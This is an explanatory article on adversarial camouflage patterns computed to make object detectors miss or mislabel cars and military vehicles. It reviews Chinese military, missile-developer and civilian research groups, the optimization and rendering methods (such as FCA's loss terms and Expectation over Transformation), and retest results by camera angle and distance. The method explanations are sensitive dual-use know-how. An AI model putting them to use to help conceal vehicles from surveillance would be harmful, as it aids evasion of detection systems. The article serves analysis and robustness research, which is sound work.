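# Physical adversarial camouflage against vehicle and aircraft detectors in Chinese research

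## What is adversarial camouflage, and how does it differ from ordinary camouflage?

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern computed to make an object detector make errors about the object carrying it, usually a car, military vehicle or aircraft. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Chinese universities, military academies and aerospace institutes publish methods for computing these patterns and testing them against ground and overhead cameras.

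Ordinary camouflage is designed to deceive human eyes. Its simplest form, background matching, imitates the surroundings. An adversarial pattern is designed to deceive a model and need not imitate anything, and many are more conspicuous than the paint they replace. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares such a pattern with the wraps that hide the design of cars on road tests. Both look suspicious to people, but a model still identifies the car correctly under the test wrap and mistakes it for a bird under the adversarial pattern.

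### What an object detector reports

A detector takes an image and returns a long list of candidate boxes. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes each candidate with six quantities: two coordinates for the center of the box, its width, its height, an objectness score and a set of class probabilities. Objectness is the model's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. The class probabilities cover a fixed set of categories, such as the 80 in COCO, a widely used collection of labeled everyday photographs. The list is long because the model makes predictions across the whole image. YOLOv2, the detector that *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) targets, divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions per cell, so an image of 640 by 640 pixels yields 2,000 candidates.

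The detector has to discard nearly all of these boxes. YOLO-type software multiplies objectness by class probability to get a final score for each box, as *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes, and discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Many detectors also run non-maximum suppression, which removes overlapping duplicates. The system's operator chooses the threshold. A car with a score of 0.45 appears on the screen if the threshold is 0.4, but not if it is 0.5. An attacker therefore only needs to push the score below the threshold, not to zero, and an attack that succeeds at one threshold may fail at another.

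A box can also sit in the wrong place, so testers compare it with a reference box, usually one that a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union, or IoU, and *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.5 as the typical cut-off. According to *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021), a detection counts as correct if its score clears the confidence threshold, its class is right and its IoU clears the cut-off. Even a box of exactly the right size reaches an IoU of only 0.5 if it lies a third of its width too far to the left. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports that some boxes on radar images looked right but still failed the overlap test, and it also gives results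 at a cut-off of 0.25.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several detector designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions likely to contain an object, then classifies and refines each one. A single-stage detector such as SSD or the YOLO family saves time by predicting classes and boxes across the whole image in one pass. A transformer detector such as DETR predicts the objects as one set, and is trained by matching each real object to a single prediction. A pattern computed against one design may have little effect on another. The evidence is also dated, since existing methods typically optimize against detectors such as R-CNN or YOLOv3, according to Xie and colleagues, while *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) already covers versions up to YOLO27.

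### From invisible noise to printed patches

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) gives a common illustration, in which noise too faint for a person to notice makes a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This kind of attack requires control over the image's pixels, but someone who wants to hide a truck from a drone controls only the truck.

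In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google (2017) dropped the requirement that an adversarial change be invisible. They computed a small, conspicuous image that they could print and place in any scene to fool a classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture. The model classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch was on the table. They expected an object detector to detect the patch as a toaster, with no effect on its detections in the rest of the image.

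Hiding something from a detector therefore required a different target. Two years later, Thys and colleagues computed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimeters for a person to hold in front of the body, and designed it to lower the detector's scores for that person's own box. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed area on or near an object. Adversarial camouflage extends the computed texture over much or all of the object's surface, so some of it faces the camera from most directions.

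Both usually start as a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the detector, including its internal parameters. A pattern transfers if it also works against a detector that was not used to compute it. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patches transferred poorly to completely different designs such as Faster R-CNN. Transfer matters more than white-box success for military use, because an attacker is unlikely to have access to an opponent's software.

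### Vanishing and mislabeling

A pattern can stop a detector from drawing a box around an object, or it can leave the box and change the label. Thys and colleagues compared the two by computing separate patches to lower the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of both. They pasted the patches into a standard set of pedestrian photographs and measured the share of people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4. This was 26% with the objectness patch, 39% with the product patch, 78% with the class patch, and 87% with a control patch of random noise. The baseline is 100% by construction, because the reference boxes came from the same detector. All these figures come from a digital test, and the researchers tested the printed patch only qualitatively, on video.

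The class patch did badly because lowering the score for "person" tends to raise the score for another class. One patch that attacked the product of the objectness and class scores came out looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labeled it as one. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) had a similar problem with a car. Its patches against the product barely reduced objectness, apparently because the class score was easier to lower and a low class score is enough to make the product small. The best target also depends on the detector. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), patches worked well against YOLOv5 when they targeted objectness, and against Faster R-CNN when they targeted the class score. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto (2023) lowers the scores of all valid classes together so that no other label takes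 over.

A vehicle is much better hidden when the detector misses it than when the detector mislabels it. A tank that the software labels as a boat still has a box around it, and the box may prompt an analyst to look. Published success rates often combine the two outcomes.

### How researchers compute a pattern

Nearly all later methods solve the same optimization problem. They look for the texture that maximizes the detector's average error over many views of the object. If one combines the objective of Wang and colleagues with an explicit average over views, it reads:

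$$T^{*}=\arg\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[J\big(F(\Phi(R(M,T;v))),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

*R* is a program that draws the 3D model *M* with the texture *T* on it, as a camera would capture it from view *v*. The function *Φ* places the drawn vehicle in a scene, *F* is the detector, *Y* is the correct answer, and *J* measures how far the detector's output is from *Y*. 𝔼 is the average over views from a chosen range *V* of angles, distances and lighting conditions. The detector stays fixed. The optimization starts with a texture such as random noise. It then repeatedly draws a batch of views, measures the error, calculates which color change at each point of the texture would increase the error, and changes the colors slightly in that direction.

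*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging and named it Expectation over Transformation. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved slightly. Athalye and colleagues randomly varied pose, distance, light and camera noise at every step of the optimization, and had the results 3D-printed in color. Across 100 photographs of a printed turtle from varied viewpoints, a classifier labeled it "rifle", the intended error, in 82%, something else wrong in 16%, and "turtle" in 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso produced that error in 59% of photographs and was classified correctly in 10%.

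Athalye and colleagues observed that making an adversarial pattern work from a wider range of views generally requires altering the surface more strongly. This largely explains why vehicle patterns, which have to work from all sides, tend to be garish. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe a trilemma between effectiveness, stealth and robustness, and find that existing methods usually compromise among them.

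Two penalties keep the computed texture within reach of a printer and a camera. Without them the optimizer is free to produce fine-grained noise in colors that no ink reproduces. The smoothness penalty, in the version that Wang and colleagues use, adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{(k,l)\in N}(x_k-x_l)^2$$

Here *x* is the value of a pixel, and *N* is the set of all pairs of pixels that touch side by side or one above the other. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, two neighbors at 0.2 and 0.8 cost 0.36, and two equal neighbors cost nothing, so the optimizer drifts toward larger patches of even color. The printable-color penalty, or non-printability score, measures for each pixel *p* of the pattern *P* the distance to the nearest color *c* in a set *C* that a printer can produce:

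$$L_{\text{print}}=\sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

Researchers multiply each penalty by a weight and add it to the quantity they minimize, which in Thys and colleagues' case is the highest objectness score in the image. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes both penalties as usual for patches meant for the real world, but notes that patches made this way are still conspicuous. Brown and colleagues left out the color penalty and suggested that this might explain why their printed patch did worse against an unfamiliar phone app than they expected from their digital tests.

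That leaves the drawing program *R*. Optimizing the texture requires calculating how a change at one point alters the final image, but ordinary graphics software only turns a 3D scene into a picture. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) defines a differentiable renderer as one that can also pass gradients, the directions of improvement, from the image back to the scene. For a fixed pose this can be simple. Athalye and colleagues write the image as *Mx* + *b*, where *x* is the texture, *b* the background and *M* (here a matrix, not the 3D model) a table of how much each point of the texture contributes to each pixel. The same table can be used in reverse to assign the error in each pixel to points on the surface. The program has to compute a new *M* and *b* for every new pose.

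The harder part is rasterization, the step that determines which of the model's triangles covers which pixel. A triangle either covers a pixel or does not, so this step provides no useful gradient. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) introduced an approximate gradient for it, and several vehicle camouflage methods, including that of Wang and colleagues, build on this renderer.

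### How researchers score a pattern

Four measures recur in the literature. They are not interchangeable.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall. Testers move the confidence threshold through its whole range, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, so a perfect score is 1. mAP is the mean AP over all classes. Wang and colleagues define P@0.5 as the percentage of correct detections with the IoU cut-off at 0.5. When every test image contains exactly one target vehicle, P@0.5 behaves like recall, although the P suggests precision.

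The attack success rate is the share of initially detected objects that the detector misses or mislabels after the pattern is applied. Wei and colleagues express it as one minus the share of the original correct detections that remain after the attack. The rate excludes objects that the detector missed from the start.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a researcher photographs a plain car from 100 positions, and the detector finds it in 80 of the photographs. The researcher then paints the car and photographs it again from the same positions. The detector still misses the car from the 20 positions where it missed before. Of the other 80 photographs, 40 still give a correct box, 20 give a "car" box that covers only the hood and fails the overlap rule, 15 give a well-placed box labeled "boat", and 5 give no box.

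| Measure (invented numbers) | Plain car | Painted car |
|---|---|---|
| P@0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Miss rate, counting every photograph without a correct "car" box | 20% | 60% |
| Photographs with no box on the car at all | 20% | 25% |
| Attack success rate | not applicable | 50% (40 of 80) |
| Average precision for "car" | 0.80 | 0.18 to 0.40 |

The average precision has a range because it depends on the order of the scores. Assuming that no further boxes turn up at lower thresholds, it is 0.40 if the 40 correct boxes all score higher than the 20 misplaced ones and about 0.18 if they all score lower, although the detector's output at the working threshold is the same. A paper could truthfully report that the pattern defeated half of all detections, even though an operator watching the screen would see the car disappear in only 5 more photographs out of 100. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch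 Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports three measures for each of eight detectors, which at least lets readers notice when the measures conflict.

### CAMOU, the first computed vehicle camouflage

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) moved from patches to whole vehicles in *CAMOU*, a conference paper that later work often dates to 2018. They wanted to optimize a pattern inside a driving simulator, but the simulator could not pass gradients back. They therefore trained a second neural network to approximate the simulator and detector together, predicting a vehicle's detection score from the pattern on it. They then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, alternating between training this network and improving the pattern. The resulting pattern was a coarse mosaic, 16 by 16 in the version that Suryanto rebuilt for comparison, repeated over the vehicle's whole surface.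 A follow-up, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), kept the repeated mosaic but found it by direct trial-and-error search, with no access to the detector's parameters and no differentiable rendering.

*CAMOU*'s effect was modest by later standards. When Wang and colleagues retested it on simulator images to compare it with their own full-coverage texture, the detectors still found about three vehicles in four. P@0.5 fell from 92% to 74% on YOLOv5, from 86% to 70% on Faster R-CNN, from 82% to 74% on SSD and from 89% to 76% on Mask R-CNN.

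Xie and colleagues also rebuilt the method, and their results allow a direct comparison with ordinary camouflage. Twenty volunteers rated how natural seven kinds of patterned vehicle looked, on a scale up to 10. *CAMOU* came last with 1.6, and a plain background-matching pattern came first with 6.3. In detector tests, again on simulated images, background matching cut the AP of Faster R-CNN from 0.48 to 0.25, although it involves no attack on any model. *CAMOU* cut it only to 0.31. *CAMOU* did better against the three newer detectors, and on YOLOv8, for instance, AP was 0.30 with *CAMOU* and 0.45 with background matching. Ordinary camouflage therefore has some effect on software too, so a fair test of an adversarial pattern should include a vehicle in ordinary camouflage as well as a bare one.

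It is also debatable whether a pattern that any passer-by would notice counts as camouflage. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a post by IQT, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, raises this question for satellite and drone imagery, where patches may defeat an object detector and yet be easy to detect themselves. The answer probably depends on how the images are examined. If software sorts through thousands of images and people see only the ones it flags, a conspicuous pattern can still keep a vehicle from being noticed. If an analyst looks at the raw image, or a second model searches for such patterns, the same pattern reveals the vehicle's position.

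## Who in China does this research?

Military universities, a state missile developer and civilian universities in China all publish on adversarial camouflage. Most authors, including most at military institutions, give civilian reasons for the work or no reason at all. Military and civilian authors share methods and data, so their papers belong to a single body of research. Affiliations, email addresses and funding lines on the papers identify only the groups that publish openly.

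### Beihang University

A group at Beihang University in Beijing produced data that several later projects use. Its core members are Xianglong Liu, Aishan Liu and Jiakai Wang, who in 2021 worked in the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues computed a pattern for a car and tested it in a driving simulator and on a toy car. They describe such patterns as a threat to image-recognition systems in general and as a way to find a model's blind spots and make it more robust, and they do not mention any military use.

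They also released their simulator images, 12,500 for training and 3,000 for testing, a 3D model of the car, and the positions of the car and camera in each image. Authors at two military institutions later used these images to compute their own patterns.

The same three researchers published a follow-up, *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), with co-authors from Beihang, the Zhongguancun Laboratory and Henan University of Science and Technology. Its method attacks classifiers, and its abstract doesn't mention any military use either. A separate Beihang group, around Zou and Shi, works in the School of Astronautics.

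### Institutes of the armed forces

*FCA*, the full-coverage car texture from 2021, has eight authors. The first, Donghua Wang, lists a civilian affiliation, Zhejiang University, and the other seven list the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Science. The academy leads and coordinates military science for all of China's armed forces, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker*.

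Three of the seven, including the corresponding author, use email addresses at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Hunan province. One of the paper's grants is a Hunan award for postgraduate research, which also suggests a link to NUDT. But an address may only show where someone used to study or work. A fourth member of the Defense Innovation Institute has a Peking University address, and that alone would not make *FCA* a Peking University paper.

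*Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists two army universities, the Army Military Transportation University and the Army Engineering University, along with Hunan University of Technology and the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. According to the author biographies, Yexin Duan and Zhengyun He took doctorates at the Army Engineering University, in 2021 and 2023 respectively. Duan now teaches at the transportation university and He at the Hunan university. A third author, Zhisong Pan, is a professor and doctoral supervisor at the Army Engineering University. Some of the four affiliations therefore probably reflect individual careers rather than a large joint project. The abstract describes a pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label, and does not mention a military use. Duan, He and Pan had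 already published a method against object detectors in 2022.

The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has its own engineering university in Xi'an. *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the university's College of Missile Engineering as every author's affiliation. *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2024) lists the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology instead, but four of its five authors also wrote the 2026 paper, two of them using the same email addresses. The 2024 paper ends with a plan to study targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, and the 2026 paper presents such an attack.

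The Government of Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) also connects the two names. It lists foreign institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, whose military or state-security connections could pose a risk to Canada. OpenSanctions' *Statements* page for the Xi'an institute reproduces the Canadian entry, which is a cross-reference to the Rocket Force University of Engineering. OpenSanctions has the same cross-reference for a variant spelling. The cross-references and the shared authors make it very likely that both papers come from the same institution. A reader who knew only the 2024 affiliation could easily take the authors for civilians. The problem extends beyond this field. ASPI reports that the Chinese military sent more than 2,500 scientists to overseas universities between 2007 and 2017, some of them under civilian cover.

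### A missile developer

*Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes from the research and development center of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, part of the state space corporation CASC. CISTEC's *中国懸念顧客の情報源*, a Japanese guide to Chinese organizations of export-control concern, describes the academy as the country's largest and most important developer and producer of space rockets and ballistic missiles, including the DF-5 intercontinental missile.

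Yang and colleagues, writing in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*, are unusually direct about the purpose of their patch. They write in their abstract that intelligent reconnaissance has matured and is widely used, and they offer the patch as a method of camouflage and deception in response. Their technical claim is narrower. They attacked a classifier they had built themselves, which is easier than attacking an unfamiliar object detector, and they do not say in the abstract which objects they tried to disguise.

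The academy develops missiles, but it also has academic reasons to publish. It has its own chapter in CASC's *2025 年攻读博士学位研究生招生专业目录* (2024), a catalog of doctoral programs, and doctoral students usually need to publish papers.

### Civilian universities

A group at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology has published two methods for camouflaging vehicles against detectors. In *RAUCA*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) warn that attackers might use their pattern against autonomous driving and transport systems, and recommend training detectors on it to counter this. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aim for patterns that look more natural to people. Their abstract doesn't mention an application.

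Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) at Sun Yat-sen University present their results in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* as evidence that autopilot systems need to be harder to fool. Their co-authors come from Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and a national key laboratory for information system security in Beijing. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) has at least one author from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, a master's student in its College of Automation.

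"Civilian" is a loose label for some of these universities. ASPI counts Harbin Institute of Technology among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry that also includes Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University. ASPI rates the risk of working with Harbin as "very high" and lists its security credentials as top secret. It classes Peking University as civilian but gives it a "high" risk rating and secret-level credentials. The database covers more than 180 institutions, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025). The ratings are one institute's judgment about whole universities, and a large university can have close defense ties in one department and none in another.

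### What the authors say the work is for

| Group | Type of institution | Paper | Object | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang, software laboratory | University with defense ties | *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* | Car | Understanding models and making them more robust |
| Academy of Military Science, with Zhejiang University | Military | *FCA* | Car | Exposing a risk to detection systems; cars chosen because vehicle surveillance is common |
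| Army Engineering University and Army Military Transportation University | Military | Duan and colleagues | Not named in the abstract | Demonstrating a threat to recognition systems |
| Rocket Force University of Engineering | Military | Di and colleagues | Car | Security evaluation, with autonomous vehicles and surveillance drones as examples |
| The same, as Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology | Military | Cai and colleagues | Car | Evading both detectors and human observers in particular scenes |
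| China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | State missile developer | Yang and colleagues | Not named in the abstract | Camouflage and deception against intelligent reconnaissance |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen | University with defense ties | Zhou and colleagues | Car | Testing and strengthening vehicle detectors |
| Sun Yat-sen University | Civilian university | Liang and colleagues | Car | Safer autopilots |

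Only Yang and colleagues state a plainly military purpose. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science and the Rocket Force university use much the same civilian language as those in Shenzhen. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) covers a civilian subject, but introduces its part on vehicle detection by noting that such attacks have "a huge impact on military applications". It gives no example there.

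A paper's experiments sometimes indicate its purpose better than its introduction does. Cai and colleagues fitted their patterns to a desert and a jungle and measured how well a model car blended into each. Those settings make more sense for hiding a vehicle in the field than for studying threats to self-driving cars. In their conclusion, they nevertheless recommend such patterns for training more robust detectors. Both purposes can be genuine, since the same pattern can be used to attack a detector or to test one.

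The use of ordinary cars reveals little about what researchers ultimately hope to hide. Researchers at both military and civilian institutions mostly attack publicly available detectors trained on COCO, which has categories for cars and trucks but none for tanks. Anyone who wants to compare results with earlier work will use a car.

Military researchers also build on work done for civilian purposes. Donghua Wang and colleagues, at the Academy of Military Science, trained *FCA* on the simulator images from Beihang. Cai and colleagues used the same images and adapted *FCA*'s way of placing the drawn vehicle in a scene, and Di and colleagues used the images again in 2026. Civilian researchers use the military papers too. Liang and colleagues compare their own method with five others, including *FCA*.

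### What a grant shows

The groups' funding also overlaps. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, supported both *FCA* and *RAUCA*. Donghua Wang and colleagues acknowledge three of its grants and the Hunan award. Zhou and colleagues list 14 grants and other sources of support, including two from the national foundation, seven from Shenzhen's science and technology program, and others from a national research program, a provincial laboratory and an education foundation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge one grant from university research funds and one from Shenzhen.

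None of these three lists names a defense program. But the Academy of Military Science can pay its own staff without a grant, so the absence of defense money from the acknowledgments of *FCA* means little. The lists also give grant numbers without titles, so a reader cannot tell what the applicants proposed to study, and researchers often credit one grant on several loosely related papers. A grant therefore shows only that a funder supported the researchers. One would need the application or the project description to learn whether the funder wanted camouflage research.

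### What an affiliation shows

An author's affiliation is better evidence, but it shows an institution's skills rather than its plans. By 2021 the Academy of Military Science employed people who could compute a camouflage pattern for an entire car, and by 2024 the Rocket Force's university did too. Their papers do not show that a commander asked for the work or that any unit uses the results. A lecturer at a military university may choose a topic because it is fashionable and easy to publish, as lecturers elsewhere do.

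The published experiments are also far removed from military equipment. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* and *FCA*, the researchers stuck printed paper on toy cars and said they did so because they lacked funds. This makes it less likely that they were working for a well-funded military program. In June 2026, Di and colleagues still called outdoor tests on full-size vehicles an important open problem.

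However, the open literature might look much the same if a secret program existed. A military that used an adversarial pattern would have good reason to hide it, because an opponent with a copy could train detectors to recognize it. Tests on real military vehicles, or against a particular opponent's software, are the least likely to be published, so their absence from journals is only weak evidence that nobody has done them. Signs of actual use would have to come from other sources, such as procurement notices or photographs of vehicles in service.

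## How is a pattern computed that covers a whole vehicle?

The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), the car texture from the Academy of Military Science and Zhejiang University, is a good worked example because most later methods follow the same steps. Donghua Wang and colleagues posted it in September 2021 and published it in 2022 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Newer methods beat it easily, but researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026).

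### Why patches and partial paint fail

FCA was developed because flat patches stop working when the camera moves around the vehicle, when the vehicle is far away, or when something hides part of it.

The effects of viewing angle and distance are mostly geometric. A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and at 90 degrees it disappears. Distance shrinks both its width and its height. A patch that fills 100 by 100 pixels at 5 meters fills 25 by 25 at 20 meters, a sixteenth of the area, and its finer details blur together.

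Printed patches also became less effective in tests as the distance grew or when they were seen from an angle. For *DOEPatch* (2023), researchers photographed each patch 100 times in each of three distance ranges. The patches weakened at 5 to 7 meters, and at 8 to 10 meters none had any effect on the detector. When the researchers photographed the patches from all around at 2 meters, they worked well only when they faced the camera. In a test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 meters. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021), Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues simulated changes of angle by distorting the patch in perspective, and found that it sometimes lost most of its effect.

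Distance also makes an unaltered target harder to detect, so a fair comparison needs an unpatched target at every distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that detection of a photographed cut-out of a person fell with distance even without a patch.

A car is harder to hide from a detector than a person facing a camera, because it has four sides and a roof, and a patch on the door is invisible from the front. Duan and colleagues write in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2022) that patches inevitably lose effect on three-dimensional objects. Painting more of the car helps only if the paint reaches surfaces the camera sees. Beihang's Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) pattern covers only part of the car, and when Liang and colleagues retested it in a simulator, the detector's average precision was 87%, compared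 with 90% for a plain car.

Occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, can make a patch completely ineffective. If a parked van hides a car's door, it also hides the patch on that door, but the detector may still recognize the car from its hood and roof. A pattern that covers the whole body still appears on every visible panel.

### From a simulator image to a new texture

FCA starts with images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with ready-made streets, buildings and vehicles (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). Each image shows a car in a street and comes with the camera's position. FCA then renders a 3D model of the same car from that position, so that the new car covers the pixels of the old one.

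The program then draws this car with the current texture. The model's surface consists of small triangles. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* describes the renderer that FCA uses, in which each triangle has its own tiny texture image. FCA changes the colors in these images but not the car's shape. This simplifies the calculation, because the program needs the renderer's approximate gradient only when the shape also changes.

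The drawn car has no surroundings, so the program pastes it into the simulator image:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = m\odot R(M,T;\theta) + (1-m)\odot x$$

Here *x* is the simulator image, *R* draws the 3D model *M* with texture *T* from camera position *θ*, *m* is a mask that is 1 on the car and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels on the car therefore take their color from the rendered car, and all other pixels keep their color from the simulator image. This pasting step is the function *Φ* in the general formula for computing a pattern.

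The program passes the finished image to YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), a single-stage detector that predicts boxes on three grids, from coarse to fine, with three boxes per grid cell. The coarse grid mostly handles large objects and the fine grid small ones.

The program then calculates a loss, a single number that is low when the detector does badly on the car and the texture is smooth:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{IoU}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{smooth}}$$

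The *λ* values set how much each term counts. The overlap term, *L*<sub>IoU</sub>, measures how well the predicted boxes match the true box. Lowering it pushes the boxes off the car or makes them the wrong size. *L*<sub>obj</sub> lowers the objectness score, and *L*<sub>cls</sub> lowers the score for "car". The smoothness term penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. FCA has no term for printable colors.

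The overlap term covers several grid scales. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), it is meant to keep the pattern effective when the car takes up only a small part of the image. Four of FCA's authors, including Donghua Wang, also worked on the survey, so this explanation probably reflects what they intended.

Attacking two scores at once can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.9, which multiply to a final score of 0.81. If the texture lowers only one of them to 0.5, the final score is 0.45, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 keeps the box. If it lowers both to 0.6, a smaller change to each, the final score is 0.36 and the detector discards the box.

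Finally, the program adjusts the texture to lower the loss, then repeats the process with images from other camera positions. Over thousands of images, the texture settles into a compromise between views.

Liang and colleagues identify two problems with this procedure. A distant car covers few pixels, so a distant view updates only scattered points on the texture. Different views can also produce opposite changes to the same panel, which partly cancel out.

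### Results on simulated images

Donghua Wang and colleagues computed the texture on one set of Beihang simulator images and tested it on another. They measured P@0.5, the percentage of correct detections at a box overlap of at least 0.5. On YOLOv5, it fell from 92.07% for the plain car to 32.07% for the camouflaged one. DAS lowered it only to 72.58%, so full coverage removed about three times as many detections. The texture was computed with YOLOv3, so the YOLOv5 result shows that it transfers to another detector, though this is an easy transfer because both detectors belong to the same family.

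The researchers also tested FCA at different camera distances and on partly hidden cars, and reported that it outperformed earlier methods across their test cases. Wang and colleagues' project page illustrates the distance tests with cars at distance settings of 3, 5 and 10, seen from elevation angles of up to 50 degrees. But these tests used rendered cars with no street or other scene behind them. The results may not carry over to a car on a road, because detectors can use the surroundings as a clue and real scenes also contain shadows and clutter.

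### What other researchers found when they retested it

Two groups later tested FCA in the simulator while presenting their own methods. Both stood to gain from a weak result for FCA, but they also tested it under more realistic conditions than the original study did.

Suryanto optimized the texture again, against YOLOv3, and compared two ways of drawing the same car. Average precision was 52% with FCA's procedure, which pastes the rendered car into the scene. Precision rose to 92% when Unreal Engine, the graphics software that CARLA runs on, drew the car and the street together, compared with nearly 100% for a plain car. Suryanto attributes the increase to light reflecting off the car's metallic paint, which hid most of the texture. FCA's renderer cannot reproduce such reflections, and it lights the car with its own light source instead of the scene's, a problem that *RAUCA* and other newer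 methods try to solve.

In a test with more camera positions, Suryanto measured YOLOv3's average precision at 77% for a car with the FCA pattern, against 91% for a plain car. A simple camouflage pattern, not optimized against any detector, reduced it to 60%, and it reduced average precision more than FCA did on all four detectors tested. A random pattern also reduced it more than FCA did on two of the four.

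Liang and colleagues got better results for FCA. They applied the texture to a car inside CARLA and moved the camera all the way around it at eight heights. Averaged over all of these views, YOLOv3's average precision was 53%, against 90% for a plain car. The height of the camera made an enormous difference:

| Camera angle above the horizontal | Plain car | Car with FCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (eye level) | 97.57% | 93.37% |
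| 5° | 99.23% | 73.48% |
| 10° | 99.56% | 64.09% |
| 15° | 98.23% | 65.75% |
| 20° | 99.78% | 70.17% |
| 30° | 96.24% | 39.78% |
| 45° | 85.42% | 10.50% |
| 60° | 45.30% | 3.31% |

The pattern had almost no effect at eye level. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tires, which the pattern does not cover and which are a strong clue for a detector. From higher up, the tires are out of view and the image shows mostly painted metal.

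The training images may be a second cause. Jiakai Wang and colleagues at Beihang collected them with the camera pointed down at angles between 22.5 and 90 degrees, so a texture computed from these images is not optimized for views from eye level.

So FCA looks more promising against a drone than against a roadside camera. But the bottom row of the table is weaker evidence, because at 60 degrees the detector also missed most plain cars. It was trained on COCO, whose everyday photographs rarely show cars from above. A detector trained on aerial images would be a much harder test.

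FCA's effect varied irregularly with distance. It lowered average precision from 60% to 52% at 5 meters, from 91% to 69% at 7.5 meters, from 86% to 33% at 12.5 meters, and from 84% to 45% at 15 meters. The larger drops at 12.5 and 15 meters support the case for covering the whole car, but 15 meters is still very close for anyone trying to hide a vehicle from a drone.

Liang and colleagues also tested FCA on five other detectors. It reduced average precision from 95% to 73% on YOLOX, a newer single-stage design, and from 96% to 68% on the two-stage Faster R-CNN. DETR, a transformer detector that works quite differently from YOLOv3, had the largest drop of the five, from 98% to 57%, which was slightly larger than YOLOv3's. YOLOv3's average precision on a car with FCA also varied with the light, from 53% at sunset to 67% at noon and 74% at night, while on a plain car it stayed at 90% or above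 in all three.

FCA's measured effect differed between the two retests, perhaps partly because the cameras were at different heights. In both, the effect was much smaller than the drop of 60 percentage points originally reported, but the retests measured average precision instead of P@0.5 and used different images.

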